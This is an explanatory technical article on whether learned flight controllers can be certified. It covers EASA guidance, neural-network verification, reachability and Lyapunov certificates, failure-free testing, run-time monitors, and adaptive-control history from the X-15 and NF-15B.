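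Under Issue 2, the applicant records the training results, measures performance on separate test data and tests each requirement. The applicant must also show that the model remains stable when its inputs change slightly and that it works in adverse conditions. After training, the developers freeze the model and remove everything used only for training. For the Citation's pitch controller, 50 of the 218 changing numbers would remain. The applicant then confirms that the model on the aircraft's computer behaves like the trained one, and ordinary software assurance applies to the code.

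The training process still matters after the weights are frozen. Issue 2 requires an analysis of whether training is stable when the data or the random starting weights change. The 1,000 training runs by Heyer and colleagues are evidence of this kind, and the lack of failures with a target critic would count in the controller's favour. A controller trained on the near-stall manoeuvre, where training failed about half the time, would be harder to defend. An applicant could still freeze a controller from a successful run, but would have to explain why it deserves more trust than the process that produced it.

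Some of this evidence suits supervised learning much better than control. For example, the applicant has to estimate the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error in development and in service. One formula in Issue 2 is

gap < √{[d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N}

where N is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the model is. Suppose that d equals the number of weights, which is probably too kind to a network, and that δ is 5%. With the 13,500 samples from van Zijl's flight, the limit for the 50-weight actor is 0.15, so a model that was wrong 1% of the time in training might be wrong 16% of the time in service. For the controller with 5,056 weights the limit is 0.79, which is useless. Getting the small actor's limit down to 0.01 would take about 6.2 million samples, or 35 hours of flight.

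Even then, the limit wouldn't be valid for flight data. The formula assumes independent samples, but two measurements 20 milliseconds apart are nearly identical. It also assumes that the model doesn't influence the data, but a controller's commands affect which states the aircraft reaches next. EASA notes that such limits are often too loose for large networks and suggests using a large separate test set instead.

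In supervised learning, each example also comes with a right answer, but nobody knows the ideal elevator angle for each state. An applicant could supply answers by distillation, which trains a second network to copy the trained controller's outputs. The second network would then have learned by supervised learning, which Issue 2 covers. EASA suggests a similar step for unsupervised learning, in which developers label the data and train a supervised model that mirrors the original. It doesn't propose this for reinforcement learning, and a certifier would reasonably ask why the first controller's outputs are right.

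Proposed Issue 03 may address this more directly. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post by mefby summarizing the proposal's opening chapters, reports that assurance can rest on training scenarios as well as data. The proposal also treats the declared operating conditions as a substitute for tracing. An applicant who can't say which requirement produced an elevator command can at least show that the controller was operating in conditions its developers had tested.

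Where the evidence is insufficient, EASA requires other measures to reduce the remaining risk. It also limits how critical a learned component may be. Under Issue 2, EASA will initially not accept supervised learning at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, and will accept unsupervised learning only at Level D. Applicants also may not assign a learned component a lower level than usual, although conventional practice sometimes allows this when there is an independent backup. A network with full command of an airliner's elevator would need Level A, so Issue 2 would exclude it even if it had been trained by supervised learning.

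### Does certification require understanding?

De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen think it would be "unwise to certify a vehicle" whose control algorithm people understand only to a limited extent, because engineers can't easily determine how the controller might fail or what it would do in untested situations. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an American research workshop, goes further by suggesting that a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe.

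The Citation's rudder shows why this might matter. The controller kept sideslip close to zero in calm flight, although the rudder's gain for sideslip was tiny. An engineer who knew this gain would want to test the controller in a strong gust before trusting it.

However, a normal clearance programme would include gusts anyway, so it would expose the weakness without anyone reading the gain. This supports the opposite position, that evidence of safe behaviour is enough. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) offers a way to organise such evidence by adapting AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning, to reinforcement learning. The developer builds the argument in steps, returning to earlier ones when necessary, and supports each safety claim with evidence. The paper's example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting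 anything, which is a very different task from flying an airliner, but the approach doesn't require a readable policy.

Conventional certification doesn't require complete understanding. Engineers often represent an aircraft's aerodynamics with tables of measurements that no simple theory reproduces, and they judge the aircraft and its controller together largely by calculation and simulation. If the results are good at thousands of test points, with adequate margins, it isn't obvious why a certifier should also need to understand the controller's formula.

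The best reason to require more than assured behaviour is probably that a controller may do things nobody intended. Tests check only the behaviour someone thought to require, so engineers also trace code to requirements and measure test coverage to help find behaviour nobody required. These two checks don't work for a neural network. Researchers had to study the Sokoban network's weights to discover its habit of taking whichever path connected first. A similar habit in a flight controller might appear only in a rare combination of speed, angle of attack and tracking error. Those who consider assured behaviour sufficient therefore need another way to search for such combinations, such as the verification tools discussed in the next section.

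EASA's position lies between the two. It wants applicants to open the black box "as much as practicable" and to control the remaining risk. The EASA conference paper similarly states that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. Issue 2 also allows developers to choose a simpler model that is easier to explain, provided it performs well enough. Unlike Rudin's strict rule, it doesn't require them to look for one.

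For now, a good explanation of a network wouldn't exempt it from the limit on assurance levels. Even if van Zijl proved that the frozen actor was linear in every state the aircraft could reach, Issue 2 would still exclude it from Level A because it is a learned component. But engineers could probably take a conventional program with the same four gains through ordinary clearance and DO-178C if they justified the gains as their own design.

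## Can proof, testing and monitoring replace understanding?

Engineers can check a network whose weights are fixed, and guard against its failures, without understanding its control law. A program can prove that the network's commands stay within limits over a whole region of states, simulations can estimate how often it fails, and a second controller can take over if it does.

### Proving a property of the network

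Neural network verification begins with a property, such as "for every state in this region, the elevator command lies in this range". A program called a verifier then tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, a state in the region where the command falls outside the range. Unlike a test, which checks a single state, a proof covers every state in the region.

The two-neuron controller from earlier, u = tanh(2e + α) − tanh(e − α), is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose engineers require a nose-down command of at least 0.1 whenever the pitch-rate error e is between 0.5 and 1 and the angle-of-attack deviation α is between 0 and 0.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes these ranges through the network one layer at a time:

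1. The weighted sum 2e + α lies between 1 and 2.5, and e − α lies between 0 and 1.
2. Since tanh always rises, the first neuron's output lies between tanh(1) = 0.762 and tanh(2.5) = 0.987. The second neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.762.
3. The command is the first output minus the second, so it lies between 0.762 − 0.762 = 0 and 0.987 − 0 = 0.987.

The lower limit is 0, so this attempt doesn't prove the property. The property is still true, because the smallest command in the region is 0.202. The calculated limit is too low because the method combines the first neuron's lowest output, which occurs at e = 0.5, with the second neuron's highest output, which occurs at e = 1, even though no single state produces both.

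Case splitting solves this. If the engineer cuts the range of e in half and repeats the calculation for each part, the limits become tighter:

| Error e | First neuron | Second neuron | Command u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.762 to 0.964 | 0 to 0.635 | 0.126 to 0.964 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.905 to 0.987 | 0.245 to 0.762 | 0.143 to 0.742 |

Both lower limits are above 0.1, so the property holds throughout the region. If the engineers extended the region to e = 3, a verifier could find that the controller fails to correct large errors, since the command is only 0.005 at e = 3 and α = 0.

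Better verifiers use linear bound propagation, which bounds each neuron's output with linear functions of the inputs instead of two fixed numbers. When neurons share inputs, the terms containing those inputs can then partly cancel. For example, if e and α both lie between 0 and 0.1, subtracting the range of e − α from the range of 2e + α gives −0.1 to 0.4. Subtracting the formulas first gives e + 2α, which lies between 0 and 0.3.

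The leading tools combine these formulas with case splitting, in a method called branch and bound. They can split the range of an input or of a neuron. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive sums unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so each becomes exactly linear once the verifier assumes its sum is positive or negative. If the bounds leave the signs of 40 neurons undecided, there are up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. Good bounds usually eliminate most of them early, but no known method is fast for every network.

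### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools and 30 sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

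Small controllers have become easy to verify. One set contains 45 networks that tell an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. When researchers first verified these networks, checking a single property took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems for these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Large image classifiers are still difficult, and the best tool solved only 63.3% of the problems in a set built to be hard.

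The collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 parameters each, more than twice as many as Dally and van Kampen's attitude network and far more than the Citation's pitch actor, which has 50. Proving limits on a single command from either of the two smaller controllers should therefore be feasible. The attitude network may be harder to analyze than its size suggests because it has nine inputs. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 10,000 cases for four inputs but a billion for nine.

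A verifier, like a test, checks only the properties someone thought of, but a property can be broad enough to catch behaviour that nobody imagined. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The task is to check whether its command stays within a fixed margin of a linear formula throughout a region. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in one.

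Engineers could do the same with the linear law that van Zijl extracted from the Citation's actor. If a verifier proved that the actor stays within 0.2 degrees of elevator of this law throughout a given region, that would rule out any larger difference there, whatever the cause. The proof would also supply the missing limit on how far a readable copy can differ from its network. It would do more than replace understanding, because engineers would know the control law in that region to within 0.2 degrees. Where the actor's response curves strongly, they would need a wider margin or many small regions, each with its own formula.

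Verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The winner did so once, and an unfinished tool did so 955 times. Some disagreements come from rounding, because a proof may assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on a computer with limited precision. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no errors and solved 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, so a certifier might have to rely on a verifier whose code no person wrote. As a remedy, Ladner and colleagues name the long-term goal of having verifiers output proofs that a separate program can check.

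### From one command to a whole flight

An aircraft may oscillate or stall even if every elevator command is within a sensible range. To rule this out, engineers have to analyse the controller and the aircraft together. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, call this joint analysis a key challenge. Four tools took part in their 2026 competition for such closed-loop problems.

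The usual method is reachability analysis. It starts with a set of states and calculates a set that contains every possible next state, then repeats this for each time step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the flight is safe for that many steps. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated sets may include states the aircraft can't reach.

This excess can grow quickly. The best controller for the one-state machine from earlier, x′ = 0.9x − 0.5u, is u = 1.8x, which brings the state to zero in one step. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1, and an engineer calculates ranges for the machine and the controller separately. Then 0.9x lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and so does 0.5u. Subtracting one range from the other puts x′ between −1.8 and 1.8, although its true value is zero. Each further step multiplies the range by 1.8. After ten steps, a fifth of a second at the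 Citation's rate, the range runs from −357 to 357.

Many tools introduce further errors by storing each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the motion rotates a square by 45 degrees, the smallest such box around it has twice the area, and ten such rotations enlarge the area about a thousandfold.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce the first kind of error with a tool called CLIPPER, which puts the network and the equations of motion into one calculation so that terms like 0.9x and 0.5u can cancel across many time steps. It can also split the set of states partway through a flight, not just at the start. They compared it with five other tools on 12 standard problems. CLIPPER completed the analysis of ten, and the next best tool, CORA, completed eight. CORA was faster on the problems in which a vehicle turns, probably because it stores sets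 in more flexible shapes than boxes. No tool could complete the analysis of a quadrotor with twelve state variables or a docking spacecraft with four.

These problems cover 10 to 50 time steps, which for the Citation's controller would be at most one second of flight. Some also cover only very small sets of starting conditions. In one, a vehicle about 10 units from its target starts within a square 0.05 units wide. This approach is still far from being able to prove a whole flight safe from every possible starting condition.

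### Certificates

A certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state, much like the energy of a swinging pendulum. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step, so the machine must approach the target. A barrier function is below a threshold in the starting states and above it in the unsafe ones. If no step can raise it past the threshold, the machine never becomes unsafe. Both proofs require checking only single steps, and they hold for flights of any length.

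For the one-state machine, V(x) = |x| is a suitable Lyapunov function because it falls whenever |0.9x − 0.5u| is less than |x|. For a positive x, this means that u must lie between −0.2x and 3.8x, and for a negative x the two limits swap places. Any continuous control law between these lines brings the state to zero, whatever its shape. A verifier could check that a network stays between the lines, and that would complete the proof even if nobody knew what the network does there.

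Engineers rarely know a suitable V for a complicated machine, so researchers train a second network to act as V. The proof depends only on whether the conditions hold, so it is valid even if this network is as hard to understand as the controller.

### The docking spacecraft

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) shows how difficult such proofs were at the time. The controller in the paper uses thrusters to dock one spacecraft with another in two dimensions, and must obey a speed limit that gets stricter as the two get closer.

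The researchers first tried to verify an existing type of controller, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow, and the verifier found counterexamples in many regions. In one counterexample, the spacecraft moved steadily away from its target for many steps before turning round. To make the controller easier to verify, they cut the layers to 20 neurons each, replaced tanh with ReLU, trained from starting points within 5 metres instead of 150, and changed the reward to favour flying straight to the target.

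For the new controller, Mandal and colleagues proved that from any state in a region 50 metres wide, either the distance to the target or the speed is lower after some number of steps between 1 and 12. Since the speed can't fall forever, the spacecraft must eventually begin to approach. The proof required splitting the region into 71 subregions. Half of these took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes. The proof didn't establish that the spacecraft docks, because the spacecraft might approach for a while and then drift away again. They left ruling this out for later work.

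They also tried reachability analysis, without success. In one version, they divided the states into cells and worked out which cells the spacecraft could move to from each. They found loops of cells in which the spacecraft might circle forever, and using smaller cells didn't remove them.

Certificates worked better. In a companion paper, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, trained the controller together with a certificate network that had two layers of 30 neurons. The certificate had to satisfy three conditions:

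- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is greater than 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state where V is at most 1, each step lowers V by at least 0.0000001 until the spacecraft reaches the target.

After each round of training, a verifier searched for counterexamples. The researchers added states near each counterexample to the training data and trained again, until the verifier found none. Within a 12-hour limit, a single certificate covered starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis. To cover more distant positions, they trained several controllers, each bringing the spacecraft into the region covered by the next. Five controllers extended this to 11 metres in about 5.7 hours of computing. This proved that the spacecraft docks and obeys the speed limit.

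However, the guarantee includes no useful deadline. If V can fall as low as −10, the value assigned to the target, and falls by only 0.0000001 per step, the spacecraft could take 110 million steps to arrive. In simulation, most of the networks tested docked in 50 to 60 steps.

Checking a finished certificate has since become routine for small systems. The 2026 verification competition included 12 certificate problems for control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools solved all of them with an average time limit of 90 seconds per problem. Two tools also solved all 80 stability problems for a simplified quadrotor. An aircraft has twelve state variables even if engineers ignore the bending of its wings, so a certificate for a complete flight would be considerably harder to check.

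### Does the proof apply to the real aircraft?

Every closed-loop proof is about a model, so even a correct proof may not hold for the real system. In the quadrotor problems, the model is a small neural network trained to imitate the equations of motion. CLIPPER calculates the motion in separate steps, so its results don't cover what happens between them. Immrax, one of the tools in the closed-loop competition, treats the controller as if it acted continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

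Conventional clearance also relies on a model, and engineers allow for its errors by requiring margins. A proof can do the same by covering a range of models. For the one-state machine with u = 1.8x, V(x) = |x| falls as long as the effect of the control is between 0 and 1.05, and its expected value is 0.5. One proof therefore covers both an actuator that has lost three quarters of its effect and one that is twice as strong as expected. But engineers have to choose the range beforehand, and ice on the wings could change the aircraft in a way that no number in the model represents. Flight tests are still needed to find out whether the real aircraft lies within the range.

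### What can failure-free tests establish?

Testing needs no equations and no certificate, and it works for a network of any size. If a controller fails in a proportion p of flights, the probability of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so after n flights without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below that limit. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 flights the limit is 1%. If one of the flights fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then change the controller, they have to start counting again.

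Before choosing their final design, Mandal and colleagues simulated networks of various sizes 4,000 times each. A network with two layers of 64 neurons obeyed the speed limit and docked in 100% of runs. If no run failed, the true failure rate is probably below 0.075%, or one in 1,333. But the published figures are whole percentages, so 100% could include up to 20 failures.

The same simulations show why it matters what the tests measure. A network with two layers of four neurons also obeyed the speed limit in 100% of runs, so it would have tied for first on safety alone, but it docked in only 10% of runs. Safety did not consistently improve or worsen with network size. A network with two layers of 32 neurons always docked but obeyed the speed limit in just 5% of runs, while one with two layers of 200 obeyed it in 92%.

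By the rule of three, showing that a controller meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion failure-free hours. In simulation, 10,000 computers each running a thousand times faster than real time would complete those hours in less than two weeks.

The rule applies only if the test flights resemble real ones, with gusts, faults and pilot inputs occurring as often as they do in service. Nobody knows these frequencies to one part in a billion. If the simulator leaves out a kind of icing that occurs once in ten million hours and makes the controller fail, the simulated flights will never reveal that its failure rate is a hundred times too high. *Science of Safe AI* lists a lack of relevance to real use and a lack of good measures of coverage among the main weaknesses of testing.

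Engineers can also search for failures deliberately, for example by adjusting a simulated gust until the aircraft behaves as badly as possible. This finds faults much faster than simulating random flights. But such a search doesn't sample flights as they occur in service, so engineers can't use the rule of three to estimate a failure rate from its result.

### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance limits the consequences if the network fails. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state, and if the aircraft gets too close to danger, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over. In DARPA's F-16, the pilot does this job with a switch. The safety argument then depends on the monitor and the backup, which people can understand, although EASA's Issue 2 wouldn't lower the network's assurance level because of them.

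Some designs correct the network's command instead of switching the network off. Raguse and colleagues use a safety filter that does this in their simulated aircraft. At each moment, the filter considers the commands that satisfy a barrier condition and picks the one closest to the network's proposal. In the one-state machine, suppose x must not exceed 2, x is now 1.8, and the learned controller proposes u = −1. The next state would be 1.62 + 0.5 = 2.12, so the filter changes the command to −0.76, which brings the state exactly to 2.

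The filter also relies on a model. If the prediction could be wrong by 0.1, the filter has to aim for 1.9 and change the command to −0.56. A larger allowance for error makes the filter change learned commands more often, even when they would have been safe. To keep the allowance small, Raguse and colleagues estimate the model's error during flight, but they still have to assume limits on the error's size and rate of change.

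The filter can also interfere with the learned controller. In this study, the controller was trained to correct differences between the expected and the actual motion. An intervention by the filter looks like such a difference, so the controller would push against it. To prevent this, the expected motion includes the filter's corrections.

A monitor also has to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones, and a state is safe only if the backup can still recover from it. Identifying these states is harder than knowing the aircraft's limits. Suppose an aircraft must stay above a certain altitude, is sinking at 20 metres per second, and can slow its descent at half the acceleration of gravity. It will lose another 41 metres before it levels off. If detection and response take a second, it will lose 20 metres more, so the monitor has to act at least 61 metres above the limit.

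For an undamaged aircraft, engineers can calculate these states in advance, just as they already calculate a flight envelope, but a fault can make the calculations wrong. If damage to the tail halves the rate at which the aircraft can pull up, it needs 102 metres instead of 61, and a monitor set for 61 acts too late. The backup may depend on the same damaged tail, and the monitor may depend on the same faulty sensor as the network. *Science of Safe AI* points out that monitors in general often cannot determine the true situation while the system is running.

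## What changes when the controller keeps learning in service?

The proofs and tests in the previous section apply to one set of weights. If the controller keeps learning, the aircraft soon flies with weights that nobody has tested. An explanation also stops applying once the weights change, which is why van Zijl could explain IDHP only during stretches of flight in which its weights barely changed.

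Checking every new set of weights wouldn't solve the problem, even if a computer could do it fast enough. Suppose a machine has two state variables, x and y, and learning moves its controller back and forth between two settings:

- Setting A: x′ = 2y and y′ = 0
- Setting B: x′ = 0 and y′ = 2x

With either setting frozen, the machine reaches zero within two steps from any starting point, so both would pass a stability check. But alternating between them at every step makes the machine unstable. If A acts first, from x = 0 and y = 1, the state goes to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and keeps doubling.

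The learning rule is itself a fixed program, so in principle an engineer could treat the weights as additional state variables and verify the aircraft, the controller and the learning rule as one large system that never changes. The boundedness proofs below take roughly this approach. But IDHP's pitch controller would add 218 variables, and the reachability tools in the previous section could not handle a quadrotor with twelve. Tests would also have to cover different flight histories, because two aircraft in the same state may have learned different things before reaching it.

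Freezing the controller has risks too. In the iADP flight tests, all five failures occurred when the controller learned in separate phases and froze its estimates, some of which were wrong. A frozen controller also can't relearn after a fault, and the ability to do so is the main reason for wanting a controller that learns in flight.

### The X-15

Adaptive flight control is much older than reinforcement learning. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains in flight. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describe how it worked. The designers wanted the gains as high as possible without making the aircraft unstable. A filter picked out the part of the control signal near 0.5 hertz, where they expected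 instability to show, and the controller compared its size with a fixed threshold:

y = |filtered control signal| − threshold

If y was positive, the aircraft was starting to oscillate, so the controller lowered the gain. Otherwise it raised the gain. Nobody had to work out a gain schedule. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as highly as the other two aircraft or higher, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

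On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies this as the only aerospace accident up to then in which a crew member died on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi, Statler and Orr give the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and Adams apparently misread his main attitude display, which had two modes, and didn't correct the drift. He reported a spin at 10:34:01, and the aircraft came out of it at 10:34:30 in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive controller, the MH-96, began to drive the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move,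 and the resulting loads broke the aircraft apart within another 17 seconds.

Engineers already knew the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues think Adams could probably have prevented the final oscillation by switching off the MH-96, as the procedure for manual control required. They blame the accident on several causes, including untested equipment and ground controllers who kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. The adaptive controller was only the last of these, but it prevented recovery after the spin had ended.

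Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the flight in simulation, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and dived much like the real one, and its adaptive gains began to oscillate. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the manoeuvre. When a control surface has reached its limit, some tracking error remains whatever the gains are, and a simple learning rule would keep changing the gains in response. One improvement in the new controller is that it estimates how much of the error comes from the limit and adapts only to the rest.

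Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but one simulated flight cannot support so broad a claim. Their model did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin, and it did not include a pilot who could misread a display. According to Barshi and colleagues, the real electrical disturbance had also ended before Adams reported the spin, so the simulated lasting loss of control on one side is a rough substitute for it. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), a later paper by Dydek and colleagues, more cautiously describes their analysis as a study of "how and what if" scenarios.

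### The F-15's seven weights

NASA's later experiments on a modified F-15 provide better evidence about learning, because engineers recorded the networks' weights in flight for later analysis. A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and three small neural networks added corrections for pitch, roll and yaw. The networks had no hidden layers, so each simply multiplied its inputs by weights and added up the results. The pitch network had only seven weights, and each weight worked like an ordinary gain, which made the networks easier to understand than most learned controllers.

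Each weight changed 80 times a second in proportion to the tracking error, while a damping term pulled it back towards zero. As safeguards, the engineers limited the size of each weight and set up dead zones, so that errors below a certain size caused no learning. They flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, without any failure, and set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw.

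Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report what happened when software held the left half of the tail in a fixed position. Pulling the stick back then rolled the aircraft faster than it pitched. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easily they could hold their position, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10:

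| Tail surface fixed at | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° from trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| −2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| −4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | pitch 4, roll 4 |

The pilots generally found that learning improved the pitch response. But in two of pilot B's three flights with learning, the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll as the pilot tried to correct it. Differences between the three failures can't explain this, because without learning the aircraft responded almost identically to small commands in all three. The networks learned different weights on different flights. The pilots were learning too, since pilot A's rating for the same failure improved from 5 to 3 between two flights with the networks switched off.

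Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found the cause by putting the recorded weights into a linear model and changing them one at a time. The main cause was a weight of 0.33 that fed roll commands into the pitch correction. This weight usefully reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot moved the stick sideways. A roll weight could have cancelled its side effect by moving from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5. It didn't move because, even during the oscillation, the roll errors stayed within the dead zone, the range of small errors that the network ignored to avoid learning too much.

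Being able to read the weights helped a great deal after the flight, but it didn't let anyone predict which weights the network would learn, because that depended on how each pilot moved the stick.

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes later flights that tested a different failure. Engineers made the F-15 less stable by changing how its canards, the small wings near the nose, responded to angle of attack. In the most severe case flown with learning, the gain margin was 5.0 decibels, up from 1.7 without learning, and the phase margin was 46 degrees, up from 17. Learning therefore brought a nearly unstable aircraft close to the usual minimums of 6 decibels and 45 degrees.

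But the weights didn't settle, especially with the larger failures. Each test ended with a frequency sweep, in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth faster and faster. No aircraft could have kept up with the fastest movements, but the networks treated the resulting errors like any others and raised the gains. When the pilot repeated the sweep, one weight reached its limit. The aircraft now followed its commands more closely but had less stability margin at high frequencies, and Bosworth warns that continued learning could eventually have set off structural vibrations. The network could not have avoided this, because it learned only from tracking error, and a shrinking margin causes no tracking error until the aircraft starts to oscillate. Normal flights don't include frequency sweeps, but Bosworth notes that a gust or an abrupt manoeuvre to avoid a collision might have a similar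 effect.

To calculate the margins, Bosworth had to hold the weights constant, and used their average over the sweep, a choice the paper calls somewhat arbitrary. Comparisons with weights from other moments suggested that the approximation was reasonable, but the 46-degree phase margin is still that of a controller with averaged weights rather than the one flying at any given moment.

### Keeping the weights inside a set

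The simplest way to bound learning is to limit the weights, as the F-15's engineers did. With one limit per weight, the program just cuts off any change that goes too far. For many weights together, adaptive control often uses a projection operator, which limits them smoothly. Let θ be the list of weights, y the change that the learning rule proposes, and ‖θ‖ the length of the list (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The engineer chooses an inner radius m and an outer radius M, and defines

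f(θ) = (‖θ‖² − m²) / (M² − m²)

which is 0 at the inner radius and 1 at the outer one. The operator replaces y with

Proj(θ, y) = y − f(θ) · θ(θᵀy) / ‖θ‖²

if the weights are beyond the inner radius and y points outward, which means that θᵀy is positive. In all other cases it leaves y unchanged.

The fraction θ(θᵀy)/‖θ‖² is the outward part of the proposed change, and f determines how much of it to remove. For example, with m = 4, M = 5 and a proposed change of (1, 1), the operator removes 47% of the outward part at θ = (2.7, 3.6), which has length 4.5, and all of it at θ = (3, 4), which has length 5. At (3, 4) the outward part is (0.84, 1.12), so the remaining change is (0.16, −0.12), which points along the boundary. In continuous time, the weights therefore can never leave the permitted region. But a computer takes finite steps, and a full step in that direction ends slightly outside the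 boundary, at length 5.004, so a digital version also has to move the weights back to the nearest permitted point.

Projection is popular because it doesn't spoil a stability proof. If θ* is a set of good weights inside the inner radius, then

(θ − θ*)ᵀ [Proj(θ, y) − y] ≤ 0

The operator's correction never points away from the good weights, so a proof that worked without the operator still works with it, provided the good weights are within the limits. If a fault moves them outside, the operator stops the controller from reaching them. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suspect a mild case of this on the F-15, where a pitch weight kept hitting its limit and a higher limit might have allowed better tracking.

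Projection bounds the parameters, but whether it also bounds the aircraft's behaviour depends on the controller and the machine. It can do so for the one-state machine from earlier, x′ = 0.9x − 0.5u with u = wx. If w stays between 0 and 3, the factor 0.9 − 0.5w stays between −0.6 and 0.9, so the state shrinks by at least a tenth in every step, however w changes within that range. But if the control becomes twice as effective, the factor at w = 3 is −2.1, and the machine is unstable even though w is still within its permitted range.

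Limiting a network's weights in the same way constrains its behavior much less. If every weight in the Citation's pitch actor stays between −1 and 1, the sum that gives the gain for small signals can be anything from −10 to 10 before scaling. Some controllers in this range push a rising nose down, and others push it further up.

### What does a proof of boundedness show?

Many papers on learning controllers prove that an error is "uniformly ultimately bounded". This means that there is a limit B and a time T such that

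‖e(t)‖ ≤ B for all t ≥ T

T may depend on the size of the initial error, but not on the start time. The error doesn't have to reach zero, and it may exceed B before T.

The one-state machine shows where B comes from. With a disturbance d of at most 0.3, such as a gust, its equation becomes x′ = 0.9x − 0.5u + d. If w = 1, each step multiplies the old state by 0.4 and adds at most 0.3, so the state ends up within 0.3 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5 of zero. If w = 0, the controller does nothing and the factor is 0.9, but the error is still ultimately bounded, by 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3. A certifier would therefore need to know the value of B and compare it with what the aircraft can tolerate. Proofs for adaptive critics also usually bound the errors in the networks' weights, sometimes together with the tracking error. Knowing that the weight error is small is useful, but it doesn't by itself bound the error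 in the flight path.

Li and van Kampen include such an analysis for their controller, which adds a penalty for abrupt commands to an incremental version of HDP. The analysis holds the penalty's weight constant, but in the complete method a second learning rule adjusts that weight during flight. The proof therefore covers a simpler controller than the one they propose.

Besides the earlier assumption about the sign of the input effect, the proof assumes that the aircraft remains controllable, that its dynamics stay nearly constant between measurements, and that the sensors measure the full state without noise. The control input must also be "persistently exciting", which means it varies enough for the data to identify every parameter. Li and van Kampen call noise-free measurement an ideal assumption and say engineers must assess all the assumptions carefully before using the method in practice.

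Excitation is the hardest of these to reconcile with normal service. When a controller settles on u = wx, every change in the action equals w times the change in the state. The incremental model then can't separate the state's effect, F, from the action's effect, G, and can learn only the sum F + Gw. With w = 1, the correct values F = 0.9 and G = −0.5 add up to 0.4, but so do F = −0.1 and G = +0.5, so a model with the wrong sign for G would still predict the motion perfectly. Li and van Kampen avoid this in their simulation by varying the command and adding a small probing signal to the control. An airliner in a calm cruise has neither, so its controller would have to keep making small elevator movements or stop learning.

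A sudden fault can violate the proof's other assumptions. A jammed elevator may make the aircraft uncontrollable in pitch, and a surface that breaks changes the dynamics between one measurement and the next. The proof may apply again once the dynamics have settled, but it doesn't cover the seconds right after the fault, which matter most.

Some adaptive methods aim for more useful guarantees. *L1 adaptive control* describes a design meant to make certification cheaper. It lets engineers calculate in advance how large the tracking error can get, both during and after adaptation. However, it is a conventional adaptive method and doesn't learn from rewards.

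### Penalties are weaker than limits

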